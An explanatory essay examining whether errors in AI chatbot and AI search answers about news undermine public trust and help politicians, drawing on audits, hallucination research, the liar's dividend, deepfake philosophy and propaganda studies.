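# Public distrust of AI-generated information and its use in politics

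## The argument in three steps and the concepts it needs

Many people now ask AI chatbots, standalone tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, about news and politics, or read the AI search summaries that Google places above its search results. Both provide AI answers, meaning text that a language model writes in reply to a question. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting plausible next words. Some of these answers are wrong. On 28 May 2025 the Finnish public broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT, in Swedish, who the pope was. The answer named Francis, who had died five weeks earlier and had already been succeeded by Leo XIV. Two days later the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked Microsoft's Copilot the same question. That answer also named Francis as the current pope, and then gave the date of his death.

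Both examples come from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters graded some 2,700 answers from four chatbots and found a significant problem in 45% of them. In the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), its deputy director general, Jean Philip De Tender, argued that such errors can harm democracy, because people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all", which can put them off taking part. Other critics add that politicians can exploit the confusion.

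Written out, the argument makes three claims:

1. AI answers about news and politics are often wrong.
2. People notice these errors, or hear about them, and come to trust information less, including information from sources that were right.
3. Political actors gain from the uncertainty that results.

Each claim needs its own evidence. To establish the claim about errors, someone has to ask chatbots the kinds of questions people really ask and check the answers against known facts. The claim about trust needs evidence that readers learn of the errors, that their trust then falls, and that the errors caused the fall. Showing that two trends coincide is not enough. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports a fall in overall news trust to 37%, the lowest since 2015, alongside a rise in chatbot use for news to 10% of respondents.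 Trust may have fallen for other reasons, and on those figures most respondents do not get news from chatbots.

The claim about political gain needs a comparison. Suppose a politician dismisses a genuine, damaging recording as AI-made. Does that politician keep more support than one who apologises, or says nothing? (Scholars call the benefit of such a false denial the liar's dividend.)

Each of the three claims needs its own evidence. An error that nobody notices misinforms readers without lowering their trust. Trust could also fall while AI answers were mostly right, if people heard enough warnings about AI. And a politician's false denial might work only on supporters who wanted an excuse to believe it, without any wider loss of trust. If the first claim has a 70% chance of being true, and each later claim has a 70% chance provided the earlier ones are true, the whole argument has only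 about a 34% chance of being true.

### How an AI answer comes about, and how it goes wrong

A language model learns patterns from a very large collection of text that ends at some date, so a chatbot needs the web for anything later. It turns the question into a search, retrieves some pages and passes extracts from them to the model, which writes an answer, usually with links attached. *From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) points out that companies do not disclose how their systems choose sources, write the answer or place the links. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested four AI search tools with 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. It found that a small share of answers had no sources at all, which suggests that the model sometimes relied on its training alone.

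The best-known kind of error is the hallucination, a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model cannot work one out from others. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text used for the first stage of training appear there exactly once, the theory predicts that after that stage the model will get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong.

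Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but the usual tests reward guessing. Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, and an admission of ignorance earns zero, so guessing never lowers the score. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for errors. With a penalty of nine points, a guess earns *p* − 9(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* exceeds 0.9. Web search reduces hallucination but doesn't remove the incentive to guess, because the search sometimes finds nothing useful and a guess still scores better on average than "I don't know". In the broadcasters' study, the four chatbots declined to answer just 17 of 3,113 questions.

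Outdated facts are a different fault because the statement was once true. Some come from old sources. EBU and BBC describe a Copilot answer that reported a bird flu vaccine trial "underway in Oxford" based on a 2006 BBC article. An answer can also be outdated when its source is current. ChatGPT's outdated answer about the pope linked to a Yle page and to the Wikipedia article about Yle, which is irrelevant to the question. According to the companion *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), the correct name was in the cited source, presumably the Yle page.

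An answer can also attribute a statement to the wrong person or outlet. One Gemini answer listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Hungary's Viktor Orbán, though SVT had expressed no such opinion. Links offer less protection than they seem to, because the linked page may not support the claim beside it, or may support it but be a poor source. Asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity linked to De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, without mentioning that it was satire. A Gemini answer about Greenland cited another Gemini conversation.

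The best breakdown of how common each fault is comes from Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*. For two weeks in February 2026 they asked six chatbots multiple-choice questions drawn from that day's BBC reporting in six languages, then sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 39% of them, the search had found too little relevant information or none. In another 33%, it had found a page on the right topic with different details. One question, for example, was about the share of the world's merchant sailors who are Indian. The BBC's Hindi article gave 7%, English-language pages gave 10–12%, and the chatbots answered from the English pages. Their answer was hardly a hallucination, since the figure had a real source. Only 3% of errors came from misreading the correct page. Three language models did the sorting and all agreed in only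 about half the cases, so the exact shares are approximate, but the gap between failed searches and misread pages is too wide for that to matter much.

Users can also introduce errors. When Suzgun and colleagues included a subtle false premise in their questions, the most vulnerable chatbot accepted it 64% of the time.

### Deceived, uncertain or sceptical

A reader who accepts ChatGPT's answer about the pope is deceived, in the sense of holding a false belief with some confidence. Copilot's answer, which describes the pope as alive but also says he died in April, is more likely to leave a reader uncertain. Worries about misinformation usually concern deception, but the three-step argument depends on uncertainty, which is easier to exploit because people only have to stop believing the truth, without accepting any particular falsehood.

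Uncertainty can in turn go with better or worse judgement. Researchers measure judgement by showing people true and false news items and asking how accurate each one is. Discernment is the ability to tell them apart, and Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, calculate it as the average rating of true items minus the average rating of false ones. General scepticism means lower belief in all items, true and false alike, without better discernment. These invented scores show the difference:

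| Readers | True items believed | False items believed | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| Deceived by fakes | 70% | 60% | 10 points |
| More discerning | 75% | 25% | 50 points |
| More sceptical in general | 55% | 25% | 30 points |

A test that used only false items could not distinguish the discerning readers from the sceptical ones, because both groups believe 25% of those items. Any study that reports falling belief in fakes without figures for true news has the same problem.

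Whether general scepticism does damage depends on how much of what people see is true. If half the items are true, the sceptical readers judge 65% of them correctly, the same as at the start, because they reject more fakes and more facts in equal measure. If nine in ten items are true, they judge 57% correctly, down from 69%. Most news that people see is true, so the second case is closer to ordinary life.

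People already lean slightly this way. Pfänder and Altay pooled 67 articles reporting experiments with about 194,000 participants, and found that people told true news from false quite well, by a margin of 1.12 standard deviations. They also erred a little more by doubting true items than by believing false ones, a difference of 0.32. The extra doubt fell mainly on news that was unwelcome to the participant's own political side. This matters for the claim about political gain, since a politician facing a damaging report needs doubt only among people who would rather not believe it. (The experiments used fact-checked headlines, so they don't show how people judge AI answers.)

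### When less trust is an improvement

Whether a fall in trust is bad depends on how much trust the source deserves. Calibrated trust is trust that matches how often a source is right. Similarly, when a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. Suppose a chatbot answers correctly 80% of the time and a reader believes 95% of its answers. If the reader catches a few errors and starts believing only 80%, trust has fallen but is now calibrated. If the reader believed only 40%, they would reject many correct answers.

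Low trust in a particular outlet can also be justified. Pfänder and Altay cite research from the United States and Europe in which the public's trust in news outlets closely matched fact-checkers' ratings, and the least trusted outlets published more false news.

Calibration is harder with a chatbot because its reliability varies with the question in ways users cannot easily see. Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots, which averaged 79% accuracy on the Hindi questions and 89–91% in the other languages. They think high accuracy may even make the problem worse, because users are more likely to rely on a system that fails 5% of the time than on one that is visibly unreliable.

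The loss of trust that should worry people is spill-over, in which one source's errors reduce trust in another. If readers of that Gemini answer came to think of SVT as a partisan outlet, SVT would lose trust because of Gemini's mistake. This is why the claim about trust ends with "including information from sources that were right". Without that clause, the claim might describe nothing worse than readers learning how reliable chatbots are.

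### What each kind of evidence can show

A theory shows what follows from its assumptions. The mathematics of hallucination explains why a model trained and tested in a certain way will guess, but it does not give the error rate of any current chatbot. Similarly, theories about doubt and political advantage can show that a politician could gain under certain conditions, but researchers still have to find out whether those conditions hold.

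In an audit, researchers put a fixed set of questions to AI systems and grade the answers. This produces error rates, but they go out of date quickly. The EBU and BBC tested the free versions of the four chatbots in May and June 2025, and they asked each one to use a particular broadcaster's material where possible, which ordinary users rarely do. More fundamentally, an audit doesn't study readers, so it cannot show how errors affect their trust.

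Surveys such as Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026), which covers nine countries, can show how many people use or trust AI answers, and repeated surveys can show change. They are much weaker evidence about causes, and weaker still when the question is hypothetical. In BBC research, for example, 42% of UK adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of its news contained errors, but they were predicting their own reactions, which nobody had observed.

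Experiments test causes directly by randomly assigning people to see different things and then comparing the groups. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed fact-checks, tips for spotting fake news, or coverage of misinformation to some of their 6,127 participants in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, most of these materials lowered belief in both false and true claims. But the effects had gone when the researchers questioned the American participants again a week later. Even if an experiment shows that a single exposure changes people's answers on a questionnaire, it may not show whether years of exposure change how they vote.

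Case reports are essential for the claim about political gain because they record what happened outside the laboratory. A documented case can prove that a politician called a real video fake, but it seldom proves that the tactic worked, because nobody can observe how the same politician would have fared that week without the denial. Cases also reach the public because they are striking, so counting them doesn't show how common such events are. The answer about Pope Francis is one such case. It shows that a widely used chatbot got a simple and important fact wrong five weeks after the news broke, but it would be just as memorable if it had been the only error in the study.

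## Why doubt about facts can help political actors: the theory and its critics

Public doubt about facts helps people who benefit from inaction. A minister accused of taking bribes only needs the public to stay unsure, while the accuser needs the public to believe the evidence. A firm that makes a chemical has the same advantage over a scientist who wants it banned. Propaganda researchers described this advantage long before the public could ask chatbots about the news.

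### Doubt as a reason to wait

The best-known account of deliberately spread doubt is *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. By the 1950s American tobacco companies faced strong evidence that smoking causes cancer, which they could not disprove. They paid for research into other possible causes, promoted scientists who disputed the evidence, and pressed journalists to report both sides. A 1969 memo from the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson reads, "Doubt is our product." Oreskes and Conway found that some of the same scientists later used similar arguments against the evidence for global warming.

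The companies gained from delay because they could keep selling cigarettes while governments waited for more research. Smokers only had to believe that scientists were still arguing, not that cigarettes were safe. The tactic should fail against anyone who will act without certainty. If a health minister will act on a 60% chance that a product kills people, the manufacturer gains nothing by lowering the minister's confidence from 95% to 70%. The tactic also depends on the public still trusting scientists, because the companies were offering scientists of their own.

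### When people stop believing anything

Hannah Arendt, a political philosopher who had fled Nazi Germany, was concerned more generally with how facts can be lost. In her essay *Truth and Politics* (1967), she distinguished facts from truths that people can reach by reasoning. Someone might prove a lost theorem again, but nobody could work out by reasoning alone that German troops entered Belgium in August 1914. Knowledge of that event depends on records and on witnesses willing "to say what is", and a government can attack both. One of her examples was Leon Trotsky, whom Soviet history books left out of the Russian Revolution.

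Arendt thought that when a government lies constantly, people do not come to believe the lies but lose "the sense by which we take our bearings in the real world" and become cynics who refuse to believe anything, however well established. In a 1974 interview, she said that people who believe nothing cannot make up their minds or act, so a government can do what it likes with them. Berkowitz (2022) writes in *The Perils of Invention* that she considered the loss of truth even more damaging to politics than the loss of justice.

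On this account, rulers gain, at least for a time. But a government that keeps rewriting the past also has no stable facts to rely on, and Arendt thought that courts and universities could preserve facts if they stayed independent of it. Her conclusion also depends on a "consistent and total" replacement of facts by lies, which requires nearly full control of the press, the archives and the schools. Chatbots that get some answers about the news wrong, in countries with many competing news outlets, fall far short of that condition.

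In *The Russian "Firehose of Falsehood" Propaganda Model*, Paul and Matthews (2016) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described a method that needs no such control. They identified four features of how Russian propagandists have worked since about 2008: they publish huge volumes through many channels, they act fast and repeat themselves, they have little regard for the truth, and they don't try to be consistent. A former paid commenter described 12-hour shifts with a daily quota of 135 comments, each at least 200 characters long. After a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over Ukraine in 2014, Russian sources offered many explanations, few of them plausible, and different channels gave different ones.

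Contradictory propaganda makes more sense as an attempt to get people to give up on working out what is true than as an attempt to make them believe one particular story. RAND's *Beyond the Headlines* (2016) quotes Paul telling an audience that "a falling tide sinks all boats," meaning that if most sources deserve distrust, people will probably discount the few trustworthy ones as well. *Real Fakes* (Harris, 2022) describes a less dramatic route to the same result, in which some readers may be confident that they could tell real science from fake science but not try because checking takes too long.

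Foreign states gain from the firehose when their opponents quarrel and hesitate. In the American election of 2016, Paul suggested, Russia may simply have wanted to "create a little mayhem". But there is less evidence that the method works than its fame suggests. Paul and Matthews did not measure the effect of any Russian campaign. They started from the impression that Russia had had some success, then searched psychological research for findings that could explain it. Much of that research is about persuasion, such as the finding that people tend to believe statements they have heard before or that come from several sources. Such findings explain how propaganda could deceive people, but they don't show that it makes people doubt everything.

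The same research suggests that the firehose should fail if the audience examines its contradictions closely, because they make the source less credible. First impressions are also hard to change, so a government has an advantage if it publishes accurate information early and warns people to expect false claims. Paul compared this to handing out raincoats, which he thought more useful than fighting a firehose with a "squirtgun of truth".

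### Calling genuine evidence fake

A politician caught on tape has only one piece of evidence to discredit, and so needs much less than a firehose of falsehood. In *Deep Fakes*, the law professors Chesney and Citron (2019) named the liar's dividend and linked it to deepfakes, which are realistic recordings or images made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. They described two ways the accused can exploit the technology. One is to fabricate a recording that seems to contradict the accusation, which is risky because an expert may expose it. The other is to claim that the genuine recording is a deepfake.

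The second method requires no technology. Chesney and Citron concluded that the dividend grows "in proportion to success in educating the public" about deepfakes. A campaign that teaches voters to be wary of fake videos also makes a guilty politician more believable when he claims a real video is fake. Refuting that claim takes more work than making it. Dashti (2026) points out in *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* that establishing a video's authenticity in a war-crimes trial may require the original file, the device and expert witnesses. There may not be time to gather such evidence a week before an election.

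The accused person gains first. Chesney and Citron also expected authoritarian leaders to gain more broadly, because once people treat truth as a matter of opinion, power goes to those whose opinions are most prominent. That would usually favour incumbents, who have the larger platform.

The excuse can work in more than one way, and each depends on a different audience. In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) call one way informational uncertainty, in which listeners who want to get the facts right become less sure what the facts are. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, answered questions about police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos dating back to 2012 and that people should be patient. He didn't have to show that any particular photo was false. Schiff and colleagues expected this approach to work mainly on people in the political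 middle.

They call the other oppositional rallying, in which the politician blames opponents or the media and gives supporters a reason to stay loyal. Jim Fouts, an American mayor, said his opponents had released "phony" tapes of him making derogatory remarks, though experts had confirmed the recordings were authentic. Supporters may repeat such an excuse without really believing it, so rallying can work without a wider loss of trust. In experiments by Schiff and colleagues, false denials raised support after written reports of a scandal but mostly failed against video.

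### What a video is worth

The philosopher Don Fallis argued in *The Epistemic Threat of Deepfakes* (2020) that deepfakes reduce the amount of information that videos carry. Harris explains the idea with Fallis's own comparison. Venomous coral snakes have bright coloured bands, and some harmless king snakes have very similar ones. Where only coral snakes live, the bands are a reliable sign of venom. Where king snakes live too, the bands give a predator less information, although the coral snakes are the same. Videos used to be a reliable sign of what happened partly because, as Axios' *Philosophers tackle deepfakes* (2019) explains, faking them took so much time and money.

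Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how large the loss can be. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 0.2 probability that a senator took a bribe. Then a video appears that shows the senator taking it. The voter thinks that such a video would appear with probability 0.9 if the senator had taken the bribe, and with probability 0.01 if not, since someone would have had to fake it. The probability that the senator is guilty is now

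(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.188 ≈ 0.96.

Now suppose that the voter has heard a lot about deepfakes and thinks that a video like this would appear with probability 0.2 even if the senator were innocent. The result is

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.34 ≈ 0.53.

The video is the same in both cases, but the voter's belief about fakes has reduced near certainty to little better than even odds. That belief need not be true. Suppose 1,000 senators face this accusation and 200 of them are guilty. If fakes are as rare as the first calculation assumed, 180 videos will show guilty senators and 8 will show innocent ones, so about 96% of the videos are genuine. Voters who think fakes are common will still give each video close to even odds, and this mistake benefits all 180 guilty senators.

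How much they benefit depends on what each voter thought beforehand:

| Probability of guilt before the video | After it, if fakes seem rare (0.01) | After it, if fakes seem common (0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 (a loyal supporter) | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 (an undecided voter) | 0.96 | 0.53 |
| 0.7 (an opponent) | 0.995 | 0.91 |

The opponent's view hardly changes. The supporter goes from thinking the senator is probably guilty to thinking the senator is probably innocent. This takes no faulty reasoning, because the supporter is only applying the rule to a different starting belief. Real supporters often look for reasons to dismiss bad news, so their views may change more.

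The same calculation shows when a false denial should fail. If a second witness filmed the bribe independently, and voters consider that video just as easy to fake as the first, the undecided voter's probability rises from 0.53 to 0.84. A third independent video raises it to 0.96. Three recordings that people only half trust are as convincing as one that they trust fully. The recordings have to be independent, because otherwise a single forger could have made all three.

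It is less clear whether fakes must exist to do this damage. Harris considers a genuine video of a politician using a slur. The politician's opponents had been about to fake such a video, but dropped the plan because the real one turned up. No fake exists, yet a viewer who believes the video is rather lucky to be right. Harris argues that the mere ability to make fakes can't be what matters either, because people are always able to lie and we still learn things from one another. He concludes that the threat to knowledge comes from the probability that fakes exist, which varies by subject. A video of a politician using a slur is more doubtful than a video of the same politician uttering a platitude, presumably because hardly anyone has a reason to fake the platitude. If so, fakes do the most harm to the credibility of damaging recordings, which voters need to hold politicians to account.

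Philosophers set a high standard for knowledge, and some of their worries matter less in politics. Matthews (2023), in *Deepfakes, Fake Barns, and Knowledge from Videos*, doubts that the rarity of convincing fakes is enough for people to gain knowledge from video. Someone holding a lottery ticket, after all, doesn't know that it will lose, however long the odds. But a voter who is 96% sure that a senator took a bribe has enough reason to vote on that belief, even if it falls short of knowledge.

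Bayes' rule applies to text as well as to video. A reader who learns that chatbots often misreport the news should think it more likely that a given AI answer describes something that never happened. For this doubt to spill over, the reader would also have to think false reports more likely in newspapers. Fallis, like Chesney and Citron, was writing about recordings, and their arguments give no particular reason to expect that a chatbot's mistake about the pope would make anyone doubt a newspaper or a video.

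### Why people trusted recordings in the first place

In the first calculation the voter thought that a video of something that never happened was very unlikely to appear. One explanation is that faking was difficult. Habgood-Coote (2023), in *Deepfakes and the epistemic apocalypse*, offers a different one: people who made and published recordings followed rules against faking, and lost their standing if they broke them. (The "epistemic apocalypse" is his name for the prediction that deepfakes will wreck the public's ability to know things.)

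Habgood-Coote's main opponent is the philosopher Regina Rini. She argues that watching a video is much like seeing the event yourself, so videos can serve as an independent check on what people say. Once deepfakes exist, she thinks, viewers have to trust whoever made the video, and the video becomes one more statement that needs checking. Habgood-Coote replies that viewers were relying on other people all along. He compares a camera to a thermometer, which is only as good as the people who design and maintain it. He also quotes the philosopher Dominic Lopes, who noticed that digital editing had made photographs easy to manipulate but had not led to catastrophe, because professionals punish manipulation where accuracy matters.

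Much of the evidence for this reply is historical. In 1869, after the trial of William Mumler, who sold supposed photographs of ghosts, the *New York World* asked who could now trust the accuracy of a photograph. Two years later, Eugène Appert photographed the streets of Paris and, separately, posed actors. He combined the pictures, replaced the actors' heads with those of real revolutionaries, and presented the results as genuine photographs of atrocities by the Paris Commune. In 1898, the editor of a photography magazine wrote that "everybody 'fakes'." Film-makers used toy boats to produce footage of naval battles in that year's Spanish-American War.

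Journalists addressed the problem of fake pictures through professional standards, not new camera technology. Habgood-Coote draws on the historian Andie Tucher, who found that by the late 1890s American journalists had begun to treat accuracy as part of their profession and "fake" as an insult. Press photographers then did the same. Some papers still printed invented pictures into the 1930s, but by then they were breaking a rule that others followed.

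The calculation about the senator can take this point into account. Suppose fakes are common, so that a false video appears with probability 0.2. A newsroom checks every video it receives, rejects 19 of every 20 fakes and publishes all the genuine ones. It then publishes a false video with probability 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01, and the undecided voter who sees the video there can again be 96% sure. Who published the recording matters much more than how real it looks. Sorell (2022), in *Deepfakes and political misinformation in US elections*, likewise argues that whether people believe a fake does not depend only on its technical quality.

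This is a good answer to the claim that deepfakes make knowledge from video impossible, but a weaker one to the liar's dividend, because a newsroom's checks only help voters who believe the newsroom makes them. A voter who thinks journalists invent stories will keep using 0.2. Chesney and Citron expected claims of "deepfake" to build on years of attacks on journalists as "fake news", and those attacks target the trust that Habgood-Coote relies on. Habgood-Coote also thinks there are good reasons for pessimism about the social practices behind recordings, but he objects to treating the problem as one of detecting perfect fakes.

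AI answers add another problem because readers get a newsroom's reporting secondhand. If a chatbot repeats a report without saying who checked it, readers lose the information that made the report worth believing.

### Whether the fears are exaggerated

Some critics accept the mechanism but dispute the size of its effect. Atencia-Linares and Artiga (2022), in *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves*, answer Fallis with an example from biology, where animal signals stay useful even though some are false. They concede that deepfakes may lead viewers to accept more false videos, but think the overall threat might still be negligible. The senator's case shows how both sides can be right. If the probability of a false video doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, the undecided voter's confidence falls only from 96% to 92%. The large drop came from assuming a twentyfold increase, and Fallis's argument includes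 no estimate of the real increase or of how big people believe it to be.

In *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023), Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier made the best-known case against alarm about generative AI, which produces text, images and sound. They answered three common fears. The first is that AI will increase the amount of misinformation. They replied that false stories were already plentiful and easy to produce, and that low demand limits their spread, since most people pay them little attention. The second is that AI will make fakes more convincing. They argued that people who spread misinformation could already produce realistic images but mostly didn't bother, because a crude edit or a real photo with a false caption works well enough. The third is that AI will tailor messages to each reader. They found little evidence that tailoring makes political messages much more persuasive,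 and noted that the messages would still have to reach their targets.

These are strong arguments against the idea that AI will fool large numbers of people. They are less relevant to doubt, because the guilty senators gained from what voters believed about fakes, however few fakes there were. Simon, Altay and Mercier are closer to Chesney and Citron on doubt than they first appear. They warned that excessive alarm about AI could itself reduce trust in accurate news, which would mean that some of the people who warn about the loss of trust are contributing to it.

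More recently, *Deepfakes and Democracy* (2025) replies that since the warnings began, pornographic deepfakes have done serious, well-documented harm to women, but there is no evidence that deepfakes have changed an election. During the campaign for the Republican presidential nomination, Ron DeSantis's team used fake images of Donald Trump embracing Anthony Fauci, a public health official whom many Republicans disliked. DeSantis dropped out about half a year later and endorsed Trump. The article argues that poor quality can't fully explain the apparent lack of effect on elections, because criminals had already used a cloned voice to trick an employee of a British energy company into sending them money.

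The article's proposed explanation is that politics in many democracies already contains so much spin and lying that deepfakes cannot make it much worse. It also argues that deepfakes would be more disruptive if politics were more truthful, because voters would have more trust to lose, and that this is a reason (though perhaps not a decisive one) against reforms to make politics more honest. Readers can accept the observation about elections without accepting these arguments. An effect on an election would be hard to detect, and the missing evidence is of deepfakes that voters believed, which leaves out true recordings that they wrongly dismissed.

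The explanation predicts that false denials and fakes will do the most harm in countries where voters still expect politicians and journalists to tell the truth. Habgood-Coote's argument suggests the opposite, because those countries are also likely to have newsrooms that check recordings and voters who believe what those newsrooms report. Researchers could test this by showing the same genuine recording and the same false denial to voters in a high-trust country and a low-trust one, then comparing how much support the denial preserves in each.

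## How often AI answers about news and politics are wrong

Published failure rates for AI answers about news range from 5% to 90%, even though the audits tested largely the same chatbots. Most of the variation comes from auditors' choices about what to ask and what to count as a failure.

### What counts as a failure

In the broadcasters' study, journalists judged each answer on its accuracy, sourcing and context, on whether it separated opinion from fact, and on whether it added a slant that its source did not have. The headline figure of 45% is the share of answers with a significant problem on at least one of these criteria. The EBU and BBC found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers and significant inaccuracies in 20%. So a quarter of all answers had a significant problem but no significant inaccuracy. Such an answer might link to the wrong page or leave out something a non-expert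 needs to know.

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. It had a significant problem in 76% of its answers, nearly always with sourcing, while the other three chatbots ranged from 30% to 37%. Without Gemini, the average would have been about 34%. The four chatbots differed little on accuracy, with problems in 18% to 22% of their answers.

The 30 core questions came from real audiences, and some were much harder than others. Sourcing aside, 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant problem. The figure was 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing, and 48% for "Is Trump starting a trade war?" The trade war question has no agreed answer, so whether some of those answers count as failures depends on what a journalist considers fair.

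The broadcasters have a stake in the result. Chatbots reuse their reporting, sometimes without permission, and the broadcasters use the study to call for more control over that use and for action by regulators. The errors are still real, and the study shows many of them beside the sources they misreport. But the broadcasters' stake may help explain why sourcing problems account for so much of the 45%.

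The answers date from late May and early June 2025, when the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini ran on 2.5 Flash. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both models. The chatbots were already improving. In the BBC's part of the study, 37% of answers had a significant problem, down from 51% in a smaller BBC test in December 2024. The share with significant inaccuracies fell less, from 31% to 25%, and that drop could be chance because the two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers. In 2025 the EBU was looking for ways to repeat the study regularly, but Advanced Television reports that it was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026.

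The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, a start-up co-founded by Campbell Brown, a former head of news partnerships at Meta. In May 2026 it published *Introducing NewsBench*, an audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok with 3,136 prompts and 12,542 graded answers. In the audit, 90% of answers about the American midterm elections failed, meaning that they contained a factual error, leaned clearly towards one party or cited a state-controlled foreign outlet. Only about 36% contained a factual error, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), so about 54% failed only because of their political lean or sources.

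A composite can be high even when each of its parts is fairly low. Across all of Forum AI's subjects, about 30% of answers had a factual error, roughly 24% failed on neutrality and 15% cited a state-controlled outlet. If those faults struck independently, the share of answers with at least one of them would be

1 − (0.70 × 0.76 × 0.85) ≈ 0.55.

More than half the answers would fail, though no single fault affected more than 30% of them. Adding a fourth criterion, such as whether an answer cites a commercial source, would raise the failure rate further. Over 45% of answers cited a source of this kind, such as a retailer or a bank, which Forum AI regards as a risk but not automatically a fault.

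Some of the errors were serious. Gemini put the rise in Arkansas health insurance premiums at 65% to 67%, when the approved average was about 22%. Others were smaller, such as a share price off by a few dollars or a market date off by a day. Forum AI found the errors using AI judges, which it adjusted until they agreed with a panel of experts 86% of the time. About one verdict in seven might therefore differ from an expert's. Anthropic, which makes Claude, responded by asking to see the underlying data.

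### Wrong claims and wrong answers

An AI answer usually makes many factual claims, so the error rate also depends on whether the auditor counts claims or whole answers. The clearest example is a study of Google's AI Overviews, which now reach 2.5 billion people a month, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran 55,393 trending searches between 13 March and 21 April 2026. They split the resulting summaries into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each claim with the pages Google cited for it. People who rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts agreed with 98.

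In Google's AI summaries, 11% of claims were not supported by the pages cited. Because a typical summary made 12 claims, 58% of the summaries contained at least one unsupported claim. Both figures are accurate, so a critic could quote 58% while Google quotes 11%.

An unsupported claim may still be true. For 7.0% of claims, none of the cited pages that the researchers could check mentioned the point, and for another 1.4% the pages disagreed with each other. A cited page contradicted the summary for 2.7% of claims. For example, one summary described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to the cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. Even the 11% may be too high, because Xu and colleagues could not check social media posts. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. But a claim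 that matches its source can still be false if the source is wrong.

Political summaries did better than average, with about 6% of their claims unsupported. Google showed a summary for only 7.5% of trending political searches, compared with 13.7% of all searches. It has said it holds summaries back on sensitive topics, but it does not publish the rules.

The difference between error rates per claim and per answer also helps explain why audits rank the chatbots so differently. In Forum AI's test, ChatGPT did best by far, with a factual error in about 9% of answers, followed by Gemini (25%), Claude (41%) and Grok (43%). Suzgun and colleagues found nearly the reverse when they asked multiple-choice questions about details in that day's BBC news. Grok 4 chose the correct option 95% of the time, Claude 4.5 Sonnet 90%, and GPT-5, one of the models behind ChatGPT, 85%. A multiple-choice question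 tests only one fact, but a long answer makes many claims, any of which could be wrong. If each of 12 claims has a 3% chance of being wrong, about 31% of answers will contain an error. The two audits also tested different versions of the chatbots, a few months apart, and neither ranking alone shows which chatbot is the most accurate.

Multiple choice also raises the chatbots' scores, because they can eliminate options. When Suzgun and colleagues removed the options from one day's questions and let the six chatbots answer freely, the average error rate rose from 13% to about 29%.

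Wording mattered even more. The researchers altered some questions so that they rested on a false premise. For example, the BBC had described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. One of the answer options described the victims. The four chatbots in this part of the test had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%, barely better than picking at random from six options. Claude spotted 78% of the false premises but gave the correct answer only 46% of the time. These questions were deliberately hard, but people do misremember the news, and some will repeat their mistakes in the questions they ask.

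### Guessing and declining

A chatbot can avoid errors by declining to answer, and some used to do this. During the 2024 British general election, the Reuters Institute's *How generative AI chatbots responded to questions and fact-checks* tested three chatbots with 100 questions about the campaign. ChatGPT-4o answered 78% correctly and Perplexity 83%, while Gemini often declined to answer.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false claims, tests chatbots by asking them about falsehoods circulating in the news. The EBU and BBC note that the share of questions the chatbots declined to answer fell from 31% to zero between August 2024 and August 2025, as the chatbots began searching the web. Over about the same period, the share of answers repeating a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%, according to the Odessa Journal.

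People usually cite the second figure as evidence that chatbots got worse. But if every remaining answer was correct, correct answers rose too:

| Per 100 questions | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Declined | 31 | 0 |
| Repeated the falsehood | 18 | 35 |
| Answered correctly | 51 | 65 |

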